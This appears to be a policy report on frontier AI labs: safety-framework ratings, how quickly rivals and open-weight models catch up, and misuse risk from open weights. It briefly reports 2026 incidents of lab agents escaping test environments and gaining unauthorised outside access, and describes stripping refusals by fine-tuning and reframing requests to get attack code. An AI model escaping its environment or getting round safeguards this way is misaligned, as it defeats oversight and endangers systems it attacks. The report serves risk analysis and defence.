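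*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), a study of the policies that companies publish for managing catastrophic risks, describes how xAI handled its safety commitments. A draft of xAI's policy set specific limits on dangerous abilities. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, whose hacking ability exceeded those limits, and in August it published a final policy without them. xAI had also promised to share its test results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card, a document describing a model's tests and risks.

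Some non-profits never created a profit-making company. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in Seattle, which the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen started in 2014, publishes its models along with their training data and code. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and the chipmaker Nvidia awarded $152 million over five years to a project led by Ai2. LawZero, which the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launched in Montreal in June 2025, started with about $30 million from donors. It is trying to build an AI that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals of its own.

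OpenAI's March 2026 funding round was about 800 times as large as Ai2's five-year award and about 4,000 times as large as LawZero's starting budget. Ai2 and LawZero are both charities that have kept their legal form and purpose, but neither trains frontier models. They face little of the pressure that changed OpenAI, so their record cannot show how a pure charity would behave in OpenAI's position.

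### How independent ratings compare the labs

Stelling and colleagues graded the safety policies of 12 companies on 65 criteria. They scored each criterion from 0%, for no mention, to 100%, for the highest possible standard. A firm promise ("we will") earned more than a loose one ("we may consider"). They grouped the criteria into four equally weighted parts, covering how companies identify risks, analyse them, reduce them, and govern the process. Anthropic, for example, scored 26%, 21%, 41% and 49% on these parts, which averages to 34%.

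The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* covers conduct as well as written policies. For the December 2025 edition, eight experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas, including current harms, governance and information sharing. The institute averaged their grades on the US grade-point scale, which runs from 0 for an F to 4 for an A.

| Lab | Legal form | Safety policy score (Stelling and colleagues) | Grade in the *AI Safety Index* |
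|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | PBC, with a trust that elects directors | 34% | C+ (2.67) |
| OpenAI | PBC controlled by a non-profit | 33% | C+ (2.31) |
| Meta | Ordinary company | 21% | D (1.10) |
| Google DeepMind | Part of an ordinary company | 20% | C (2.08) |
| xAI | PBC until 2024, then an ordinary company | 16% | D (1.17) |

The two labs with a special body above management came first and second in both ratings. In the study of safety policies, the other ten companies averaged about 16%, half as much as these two. If every ranking of the 12 companies were equally likely, these two would take the top two places one time in 66, so luck is a poor explanation for the result.

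Anthropic and OpenAI's shared history explains their safety policies better than their status as public benefit corporations (PBCs) does. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and many people at both labs had worried about catastrophic risk before either published a safety policy. Both were also among the first companies to write one, in 2023, and had longer to improve it. PBC status alone isn't enough to make a lab publish a policy. Inflection AI, another PBC, was one of six companies that promised to publish one at a 2024 summit in Seoul and, according to Stelling and colleagues, never did.

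Google DeepMind's ranking depends heavily on what is being measured. It came slightly behind Meta in the study of policies, partly because its policy used looser language, but far ahead of Meta in the *AI Safety Index*, where it was only 0.23 points behind OpenAI. On governance alone, it scored 12% in the study of policies, against 49% for Anthropic and 35% for OpenAI. A link to legal structure is most plausible for governance scores, though G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, scored 38% without a non-profit parent. SaferAI, the non-profit where Stelling and colleagues did the study, had helped G42 write its policy.

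Even the highest-ranked companies scored low. Stelling and colleagues found that no company scored above 50% in any of the four parts of their assessment, and that a company that matched its competitors' best practice on every criterion would reach only 54%. They also found that several companies judge their own risks relative to those of competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry. In the *AI Safety Index*, no company got better than a D for its plans to prevent AI from threatening human survival.

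Both ratings are limited evidence of how labs behave. Stelling and colleagues graded documents, so their scores don't show whether a company kept its promises or took care in ways it didn't publish. The Anthropic policy they graded dates from May 2025, before the company dropped its promise to hold back unsafe models. Both ratings came out before the incidents and pauses of 2026, and neither includes a charity without a profit-making arm.

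### Why a handful of labs cannot settle the question

In summer 2026, a lab under a foundation (OpenAI), a lab with a trust (Anthropic) and an ordinary company (Meta) all lost control of a test. OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environment. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to outside systems after staff accidentally gave them an internet connection. Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked a third party's system because an outside testing company had set up the test incorrectly. Three cases are far too few to compare accident rates, especially because a careful lab may find and disclose more of its own accidents.

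The labs' responses are also hard to attribute to their legal structures, because the labs had other reasons to respond as they did. In September, Altman told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) links this change of tone to resignations, warnings from former researchers and the security incidents. An ordinary company whose best researchers were threatening to leave might have paused too.

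In August, members of Congress were also promoting an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on Representative Ted Lieu's website. In October, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, demanded documents on safety incidents from both OpenAI and Anthropic.

New laws apply to labs regardless of their legal structure. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own published safety policy, and the EU requires developers of the most capable models to manage serious risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company meets both sets of rules. If OpenAI tests its models more carefully than it did in 2024, both the Foundation and these laws may deserve some credit.

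Leaders and culture differ too. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety and then created a trust. If Anthropic is more careful than its rivals, the cause may be the trust or the founders themselves. Musk controlled xAI before and after it dropped PBC status, so its poor record in 2025 may reflect his priorities more than its charter.

Rost (2026) faced the same problem in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, which compares six ways of governing AI, from rules for medical devices to the labs' voluntary commitments. The weakest institutions oversaw the most capable systems in the study, so Rost could not tell whether capability or weak oversight caused the failures. Rost concluded that six cases can reveal a pattern but cannot establish its cause. The comparison of labs has about as many cases, and at least four factors besides legal form could explain how the labs behaved.

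Comparing OpenAI before and after it changed structure in October 2025 removes some of these differences, since the lab kept the same chief executive. But its models became much more capable over the following year, and California's law took effect in January 2026.

More labs would help, and so would better records from the existing ones. A case in which a board without a financial stake stopped managers who wanted to release a model would be better evidence about the effect of legal form than any ranking. Kolter's two requests for delay may be such cases. To find out, outsiders would need to know what the committee objected to, whether managers had already planned to wait, and what they changed before release.

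## How quickly published research and patents help rivals catch up

OpenAI's openness is easier to trace than the effects of its legal form, because papers and models have publication dates. For about three years the lab shared most of its work. In April 2016 it released Gym, a free toolkit for testing programs that learn by trial and error, and in 2017 it published PPO, a training method that other labs widely adopted. In June 2018 it released the paper, code and weights for its first GPT language model.

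### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

OpenAI first withheld a major model, GPT-2, in February 2019. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists ways to misuse it, such as writing misleading news articles, impersonating people and automating spam. OpenAI published a technical paper, code for generating text and a model less than a tenth of the size, but withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the data. It knew that some researchers could reproduce GPT-2 anyway, but wanted to limit who did so first and give people time to discuss the consequences.

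OpenAI then released larger versions of GPT-2 in steps. In May it published a model with 345 million parameters, partly because it thought many groups could already train an equally good one, and shared the full model with selected research partners. In August two Brown University graduate students with no background in language modelling replicated GPT-2, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. OpenAI knew of five groups that had replicated the full model. It published the full weights in November. It acknowledged that others had released larger models since August, but said it had kept to its schedule to provide a test case of a staged release.

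Withholding GPT-2's weights delayed capable outsiders by about six months. They could work from the paper, and a university group could afford to train a model of that size. OpenAI's caution had some influence on others. OpenAI reported that researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI held back the large versions of GROVER, a similar model, when they announced it.

When OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020, it still published a detailed paper giving the model's size, design and mix of training data, but it never released the weights. Outsiders could use the model only on OpenAI's servers, and most had to pay. Keeping the weights private let OpenAI cut off abusive users and gave it something to sell, so the decision alone doesn't show which reason mattered more.

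OpenAI stopped publishing its methods when it released GPT-4 in March 2023. The technical report omitted the model's size, hardware, training data and training method, citing both competition and safety. In *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*, Ilya Sutskever told the journalist James Vincent that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", though he expected that to change. Of the lab's earlier openness, he said, "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong." Others suspected that OpenAI also wanted to avoid lawsuits over copyrighted training data. Sutskever said OpenAI kept the data secret because it was technology, like the other details it withheld.

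His admission is a little odd, since he had written in 2016 that the lab should share early and close later, and it had done that. He also predicted that within a few years it would be obvious to everyone that open-sourcing AI was unwise. In August 2025 OpenAI itself released an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b. It scored 140.8 on an index of general ability, according to data from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. OpenAI's rivals had already reached that level, and its own o3-mini, which it had been selling for six months, scored about the same. GPT-5, which OpenAI launched two days later, scored well above it at 150.

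### What OpenAI did with its patents

In 2015 OpenAI's founders promised to share any patents "with the world". By August 2024 OpenAI had nine, all American, according to *OpenAI's large language model (LLM) patents* (2024), a post on the intellectual property law blog IPKat. Some were granted only nine or ten months after filing. Getting a patent that fast costs extra and shortens its life, so IPKat concluded that OpenAI wanted patents quickly, and guessed that it planned to enforce them or use them as bargaining chips.

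OpenAI announced a patent policy that October. The current version, *Our approach to patents* (2025), pledges "to only use our patents defensively". The pledge does not protect anyone who sues or threatens OpenAI, helps others to do so, or engages in "activities that harm us or our users". It does not define harm, which in the ordinary sense includes taking away half of OpenAI's customers. The law firm MBHB considers the statement "less of a promise than it seems" in *OpenAI’s patent licensing “promise” is not what it seems* (2024). In *The Substance of OpenAI’s Patent Pledge?* (2024), the patent scholar Dennis Crouch compares it with Elon Musk's similarly vague 2014 offer to open Tesla's patents.

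OpenAI's patent pledge is much narrower than the permission for everyone that the founders seemed to offer, and it may not be binding. In Syracuse University College of Law's *Professor Shubha Ghosh Discusses OpenAI’s Recent Patent Pledge*, Ghosh doubts that the pledge has clear legal backing and points out that OpenAI can still enforce its copyrights, trade secrets and contracts. Lawyers quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Patent Pledge Hints at Broader Infringement Suit Strategy* (2024) thought the company might be preparing for lawsuits from competitors and from firms that own patents only to sue over them. Patents are a good defence against competitors, because OpenAI can sue them in return, but they don't help against firms that make no products that could infringe them.

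Whether OpenAI's patent pledge is generous makes little difference to the race between labs. Since 2019, Google has held an American patent on the transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's language models, and its rivals have still built their businesses on that design. Even a quick patent grant takes nine months, and by then a lab may have replaced the model that used the invention. Infringement is also hard to prove when nobody outside a lab can see how it trains its models.

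The real barriers to catching up with OpenAI are collecting and cleaning the data, discovering by experiment which settings work at large scale, and paying for the computers. A start-up would still face all three even if it could use every OpenAI patent for free. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

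### A published breakthrough and a secret one

Google researchers introduced the transformer in June 2017 in a paper called *Attention Is All You Need*. OpenAI had recently trained an older kind of network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. A year after Google's paper, OpenAI published the first GPT, which applied the same approach to a transformer, and then built larger versions. OpenAI released a descendant of these models as ChatGPT in 2022, and Google then had to catch up.

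OpenAI might have found a comparable design by itself, but Google gave it the Transformer for free by publishing "Attention Is All You Need". This is the clearest example of published research speeding up a rival, and it helped OpenAI compete with the lab whose dominance its founders had feared. The paper was not enough on its own, because most readers lacked the money or the conviction to spend years making the model bigger.

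Several labs released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, even though OpenAI had kept its training method secret. The model had learned through reinforcement learning to work through a long chain of reasoning before answering. OpenAI released a preview on 12 September 2024 and hid the full reasoning from users. On 20 January 2025, 130 days later, the Chinese lab DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with open weights and a paper describing the method. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth of the computing power of o1, though the figure for o1 is close to a guess.

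R1 was not quite as good at first. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the consultancy SemiAnalysis, combined several benchmarks into one score and found that R1 was 12 points behind. An updated R1 closed the gap on that score in May 2025, eight and a half months after the o1 preview.

OpenAI took a year to use an idea published in 2017, while DeepSeek took four months to reproduce o1, whose methods OpenAI had not disclosed. Far more labs with far more money were looking for the next advance in 2024 than in 2017, so DeepSeek's speed does not show that secrecy fails. The secret was also poorly kept. Cloutier and colleagues note that by mid-2024 every major lab was publishing research on giving models more computing time to answer, and that one of OpenAI's papers had pointed towards reasoning models. DeepSeek therefore knew roughly where to look,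 though it still had to work out the details.

### How far open-weight models are behind

Researchers usually measure how quickly followers catch up by comparing open-weight models with closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) takes an open model's score on an index of general ability and finds the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights in November, and it grows daily until someone releases a better open model.

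Epoch AI uses the same approach with its own general index. Barry applies it to an Epoch AI index of hacking ability in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The UK's AI Security Institute gives models 70 short hacking tasks and has them attack simulated networks, one of which takes 32 steps to break into. It published its first comparison, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, in July 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, separates public benchmarks, whose questions anyone can read, from private ones.

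| Measured by | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best open model (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best American open model (Amazon's Ergo) | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking, best open model (GLM-5.3) | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, best open model at the time (GLM-5.2) | 4 months on short tasks, 7 on simulated attacks |
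| *How far behind are open models?* | 17 benchmarks of various abilities | 4 to 6 months on public ones, 8 to 10 on private ones |

The lag is longer on private benchmarks and long attacks than on public tests and short tasks. Labs can train for a public test, so the shorter figures probably understate how far open models are behind. Cloutier and colleagues, for example, still preferred Anthropic's Fable 5 for daily work, even though Kimi K3 may have scored higher on their benchmarks.

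Giving these figures in days also makes them look more precise than they are. In Epoch AI's data, the open model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, a level that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. But the margin of error on Kimi's score runs from about 148 to 159. At 150 it would have matched GPT-5, which was eight months old, and at 156 it would have matched Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was two months old. The real uncertainty is probably smaller, because errors in the scores being compared may partly cancel out.

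It is unclear whether the lag is shrinking. Cloutier and colleagues argue that open models take half as long to catch up in each new era of AI, but they have only three eras and chose where each one starts. AISI found that the lag in hacking fell from between six and ten months in 2025 to between four and seven. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its findings, puts the lag in general ability at three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. Raschka's lags at release show no steady trend either: 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024, 130 for R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

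All these methods measure the lag from a closed model's release, although its maker may have had the model for months by then. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, according to Cloutier and colleagues. Open models are therefore further behind the labs' private models than behind their released ones.

*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, distinguishes how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level from how long the follower will need to reach the leader's. A leading lab that is deciding whether to pause needs the second figure, because only that is the time it could spend on safety work before losing its lead. The second figure is a forecast, and it can differ widely from the first if the follower runs short of chips or the leader's latest advance is unusually hard to copy.

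### How knowledge leaves a closed lab

The leading closed labs now publish little about how they train their best models, but rivals still catch up within months. Papers and open weights must therefore be only part of the reason they catch up.

A lab that stops publishing its own papers and weights can't prevent others from publishing theirs. After DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model, several other Chinese labs also released open weights, including Baidu, which had been committed to closed models. Published work also helps the leading labs. DeepSeek published methods it had invented to save memory and computing power, and a richer lab can apply them to a larger model. Epoch AI therefore doubts that copying published ideas does much to help poorer labs catch up with richer ones.

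Staff moves are harder to stop. OpenAI can forbid departing researchers from taking documents, but they will still remember which experiments failed, and California does not enforce agreements that ban employees from joining a competitor. Researchers have moved from OpenAI to smaller labs such as France's Mistral AI. But the richest labs also attract staff from elsewhere. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

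A rival can also learn from a model's answers without knowing how the lab trained it. The rival sends the model many questions and trains its own model on the replies, which the industry loosely calls distillation. Google has complained that someone prompted its Gemini model more than 100,000 times for this purpose, according to Fast Company Middle East. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing the same with Claude.

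DeepSeek has shown how well a model can learn from another model's answers by training smaller models on those of R1. R1 solved 79.8% of problems from the AIME, a hard mathematics competition. After this training, a model with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6%, but one with 1.5 billion solved only 28.9%. Epoch AI estimates that such training takes around 4 billion tokens, or word fragments, of text, and thinks MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. Epoch AI considers this kind of training the most useful way for a poorer lab to keep up, and guesses that it makes the lab's computing power go several times further. That would not make up for having a tenth of a rival's computing power, and a model that only imitates another can't overtake it.

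Labs find it harder to hide that an idea works than to hide how it works. Once rivals know that a solution exists, they can put their best people on the problem with less risk of spending a year and finding nothing. In biology, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months and with little public information. Knowing that a solution existed probably also helped the labs that followed o1, but nobody has measured this effect separately from that of the published clues they had.

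Even a lab that learned every secret on the day of a rival's release might need another three months just to train its own version, according to Epoch AI. MiniMax and Zhipu AI also use much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs, so they evidently cannot copy everything. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out 64 days after the closed model it matched, which suggests that Moonshot was already working on similar ideas instead of waiting to learn them from Anthropic.

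### What a single lab gains by going silent

A lab that stops publishing keeps its lead only until rivals learn the same thing by the fastest remaining route. Suppose rivals would learn an idea from departing staff in twelve months, through distillation in six, and from another lab's independent discovery and publication in four. If the lab keeps its own paper secret, it gains four months. Stopping distillation and persuading all its staff to stay would not extend that, because the other lab would still publish after four months.

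Rivals took about as long to catch up in the most secretive case so far as in the others. When Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, rivals knew that such a model was possible, but they had neither its methods nor an easy way to train on its answers. Five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that an open model now had similar hacking abilities. They work for Anthropic, which competes with the makers of open models, and the longer lag Barry reported suggests that GLM-5.3 may not have fully matched Mythos.

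Delays of four to seven months are still useful, and a delay of seven months would cover the six months of safety work in Bostrom's example. But the closest rival of a leading closed lab is usually another closed lab, with as much money and many of the same ideas. Cloutier and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic have recently released a new model every 51 days on average. Keeping methods secret from such a rival may protect a lead for only a few weeks.

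Publishing is less dangerous when a lab is behind or level with its rivals. If three competitors already have an idea, publishing it mainly helps labs further back, most of which can't afford to use it at full scale. Publishing speeds up a race most when only one lab knows something important and its rivals already have the computers to use it. For example, OpenAI was soon using the transformer after Google published it.

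## Whether open models give dangerous abilities to people who lacked them

A published idea mostly helps labs that can afford to build a frontier model with it. But someone who wants to break into a hospital's network can download a suitable model if a lab has released its weights. Early warnings about openness mainly concerned careless developers, while the later argument about open weights mostly concerns misuse, especially for hacking and biological weapons.

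The useful measure of an open model's risk is marginal risk, the danger that its release adds to what people could already do with existing tools. A model that answers a dangerous question doesn't necessarily add any, since the answer may already be in a library.

### How to work out marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed six steps for estimating it.

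1. Name the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Find out how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence of what open models add.
5. Judge how easily defenders could adapt.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to two threats. Hackers already had free programs for finding flaws in software, and the researchers knew of no case in which criminals had used an open model to automate the search, so they judged the marginal risk low. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because users could adapt open image models to depict a particular person and run them on a phone, and people had already done serious harm this way.

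The answer also depends on what the new model is compared with. Suppose an attack succeeds 5% of the time with a search engine, 20% with a closed chatbot whose safeguards the attacker sometimes gets around, 22% with the best existing open model and 25% with the new one. The new model adds 20 percentage points over the search engine, five over the closed chatbot and three over the existing open model. A lab that wants to release the model has a reason to prefer the last figure, because it is the smallest.

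In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Seger, Dreksler and colleagues emphasized future models. They accepted that open-source software usually helps defenders more than attackers, because many people can find and fix its bugs. They expected the reverse for very capable AI, because attackers can remove a model's safeguards and train it in new skills, while its flaws are slow to research and hard to fix, and nobody can make users install the fix. They concluded that some models would be too dangerous to open, at least at first, and suggested staged releases and supervised access for researchers instead.

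Kapoor and colleagues then checked seven studies of misuse against their six steps and found six incomplete, including Seger and colleagues' treatment of cybersecurity, though they added that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong. The two groups disagreed less than this suggests, because Kapoor and colleagues were assessing the evidence about the models of early 2024, while Seger and colleagues were asking about models nobody had built yet. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a US Commerce Department agency took a similar position to Kapoor and colleagues in 2024. It found that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but wanted the government to build the capacity to monitor them and act later.

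Those judgements are now dated. The models have changed so much that the 2024 finding on hacking provides little evidence about the models of late 2026.

### What a lab gives up when it releases weights

A lab that runs its model on its own computers can watch for suspicious requests, block them with a separate program, ban users, and repair or withdraw the model. AISI points out that these measures require control over access, which the lab permanently loses when it publishes the weights. The lab's only remaining safeguards are those it trained into the model, mainly the tendency to refuse harmful requests.

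Fine-tuning, a short round of extra training, can easily undo an open model's safety training. *MAIAM* cites researchers who did this to the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2-Chat with less than $200 of computing power. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), an article that opposes restrictions on open models, accepts that it can take only a few dozen training examples and a few minutes.

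A lab cannot recall copies of an open model that people have already downloaded. In March 2023 Meta tried to limit its first LLaMA model to approved users, but the weights soon spread well beyond them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that attackers may also study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed models, without running experiments on the closed models that their owners would notice.

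A research paper gives a would-be attacker much less than a model's weights do. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that training the Llama 2 series took about $6 million of computing power at 2024 prices. An attacker with only a paper would have had to find the data and most of that money, while one with the weights needed $200 to remove the safety training and a computer large enough to run the result. Training code saves some engineering work but doesn't supply the data or the computers.

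Ordinarily, when a lab publishes how it trained a language model, the paper mainly helps other labs, while releasing the weights helps everyone with enough hardware, including criminals. But a paper that explains a dangerous laboratory technique can do harm by itself, even if it has nothing to do with AI. Code that lets a model use tools and recover from mistakes can also make a model someone already has better at hacking. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report on AI hacking by the consultancy Booz Allen, argues for this reason that testing models in isolation understates the risk.

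### OpenAI's attempt to make its own model dangerous

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how much harm a skilled attacker could do with it. Earlier developers had mostly reported how often their open models refused unsafe requests, which is of limited use when anyone can remove the refusals. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) instead retrained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it. They assumed an attacker who had expert knowledge and millions of dollars for computing but couldn't build such a model from scratch.

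The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none of them. It lost little of its general ability. They then trained one version on biology, with a web browser and material that experts helped prepare, and another on 264 hacking puzzles from student competitions and other sources. For comparison, they used several open models and o3, a closed OpenAI model. For the biology tests, they used a version of o3 without refusals.

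In biology, the retrained model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. It was worse than human experts at spotting mistakes in laboratory procedures. On four outside tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1 with a browser. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might slightly increase biological risk.

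The hacking version of gpt-oss barely improved. It did worse than o3 on every test, and no model could break into any of the simulated networks without hints. It would have needed an estimated 367 tries at each professional-level puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. An attacker could perhaps make that many tries on a private copy of some software, but the owners of a live network would probably notice.

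OpenAI was judging its own release, though it published enough for others to criticise the design. The rival open models did not get the same extra training as gpt-oss, which made gpt-oss look riskier than it was. Other biases may have made it look safer. The training data were limited and the tools simple, so a determined group might have got more out of the model. The study also compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, which was unavailable to the public. Wallace and colleagues treated that version as the upper limit of what someone could get from o3 by tricking it, but an amateur whom o3's safeguards would have stopped gains more from gpt-oss than the comparison suggests.

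Wallace and colleagues also warned that small marginal risks can add up. If each new open model is three points better than the last, no single release looks like a large step, but ten of them add 30 points. They therefore wanted labs to consider absolute risk too, and expected that even small open models might eventually reach the level OpenAI calls "High". In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

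The reported reasons for the model's failures at hacking were also a bad sign. Most were general faults, such as managing time poorly, misusing tools and giving up too early. A lab that fixed these faults to sell a better programming assistant would also make the model better at hacking.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model

If a model never learned something dangerous, an attacker can't recover it by removing the model's refusals. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some of them on data from which they had removed text related to biological threats. They flagged suspicious documents with a word list, and in one version they then used a small classifier to choose which flagged documents to keep. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training.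 Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power for training and did not visibly harm the models' other knowledge.

Researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the material removed from their training data, using up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The models resisted this retraining much better than models with other protections, which typically fail within a few hundred steps. But this much training is not a large obstacle, since each attempt took about 17 hours on two high-end processors.

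The filtered models could still use a passage containing the answer when O'Brien and colleagues gave them one. A technique called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of chosen topics, prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood extra training and supplied text together. O'Brien and colleagues note that anyone who can find the right passage could also just read it. That is reassuring for single facts, but less so for a long project in which a novice needs help combining hundreds of passages.

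These experiments used test questions to measure knowledge in models far smaller than frontier models. The result for gpt-oss was less encouraging. OpenAI cut several biology datasets roughly in half, but the model still did as well on biology as o4-mini, which has similar general ability and was trained on the full data. Halving the data probably leaves plenty of examples of each fact, so a filter may have to remove nearly all the relevant data to work.

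Filtering is even less effective for models trained on genetic sequences. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* reports that harmful knowledge can persist in these models' hidden layers, where common techniques can recover it. The developers of Evo 2, an open model trained this way, left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants, but other researchers partly restored the missing abilities with public data. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that leaving data out slows attackers but doesn't stop them, and that AI coding assistants are reducing the skill attackers need.

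A lab could also try to delete an ability after training, once a test has revealed it. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) sets three requirements for this. The deletion must work on an ability found late, survive an attacker's retraining, and leave useful related skills intact. None of the methods tested met all three. There has been some progress on genetic models. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes a way of "locking" their weights that makes retraining less effective.

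Leaving dangerous material out of a model's training data doesn't offer much protection against hacking. A lab can leave out papers on dangerous viruses and still have a good chatbot, but not if it also leaves out programming.

### Government tests of open models in 2026

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined GLM-5.2, from the Chinese lab Z.ai, in July 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) includes results from ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser into working attacks, with partial credit for progress. Later that month, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported how Moonshot's Kimi K3 did on a 32-step simulated break-in that AISI also uses to measure how far behind open models are.

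AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, is based on three new simulated networks with stronger security. AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026) gives the figures for one of the networks and lists some of the defences, including live antivirus software and fully updated machines.

| Tester | Open model | Its result | Closed models |
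|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | 21% on ExploitBench | Claude Opus 4.8 38%, GPT-5.5 41%, Claude Mythos Preview 57% |
| UK AISI and CAISI, July | Kimi K3 | 17 of 32 steps on average; finished 1 attempt in 10 | The best averaged 28.5 steps and finished 6 or 7 in 10 |
| AISI, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Finished 3 attempts in 10 on a better-defended network | Claude Mythos 5 finished 2 in 10 |

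A difference of one attempt in ten could easily be chance, so the last row shows only that the two models are roughly equal. Mythos 5 dates from June and was no longer the best closed model. A week earlier, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) had reported that both OpenAI models, with their hacking safeguards off, broke into AISI's hardest network in every completed run. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could do so.

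AISI concluded that the gap between open and closed models had broadly held while open models had become more capable, so a constant gap is not very reassuring. In August 2025, gpt-oss could not finish any of OpenAI's simulated networks without help. Less than a year later, Kimi K3 could sometimes take over a small, weakly defended simulated network by itself once it was given initial access. The tests used different networks and tools, so the comparison isn't exact, but the change is too large for those differences to explain.

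An attacker can also try again. If one attempt in ten succeeds and the attempts are independent, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success. AISI estimated in July that a long run on its simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open models, compared with $85 for closed models of similar ability. A real company might notice the first failed attempt and shut the attacker out, but an attacker with many possible targets can move on to another company.

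The safeguards that came with these models made little difference. GLM-5.2 refused most requests that stated a criminal purpose, but never refused to build an attack when CAISI presented the job as an ordinary technical task. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused nothing in AISI's tests. Independent testing did find limits to Kimi K3's abilities. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model could sustain a long attack much more reliably than GLM-5.2, but had no confirmed success on the hardest set of problems.

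The evidence on biology is thinner. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often than American models and in more detail, but it did not check whether the answers were right. A confident wrong answer would count as a failure of the safeguards, but it might delay a terrorist rather than help one. Kapoor and colleagues cited two early studies in which access to a language model gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding information for a biological attack. Those studies used much weaker models, and they measured access to information, which may not be the main obstacle to an attack.

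### Defenders with open models, and closed models that fail

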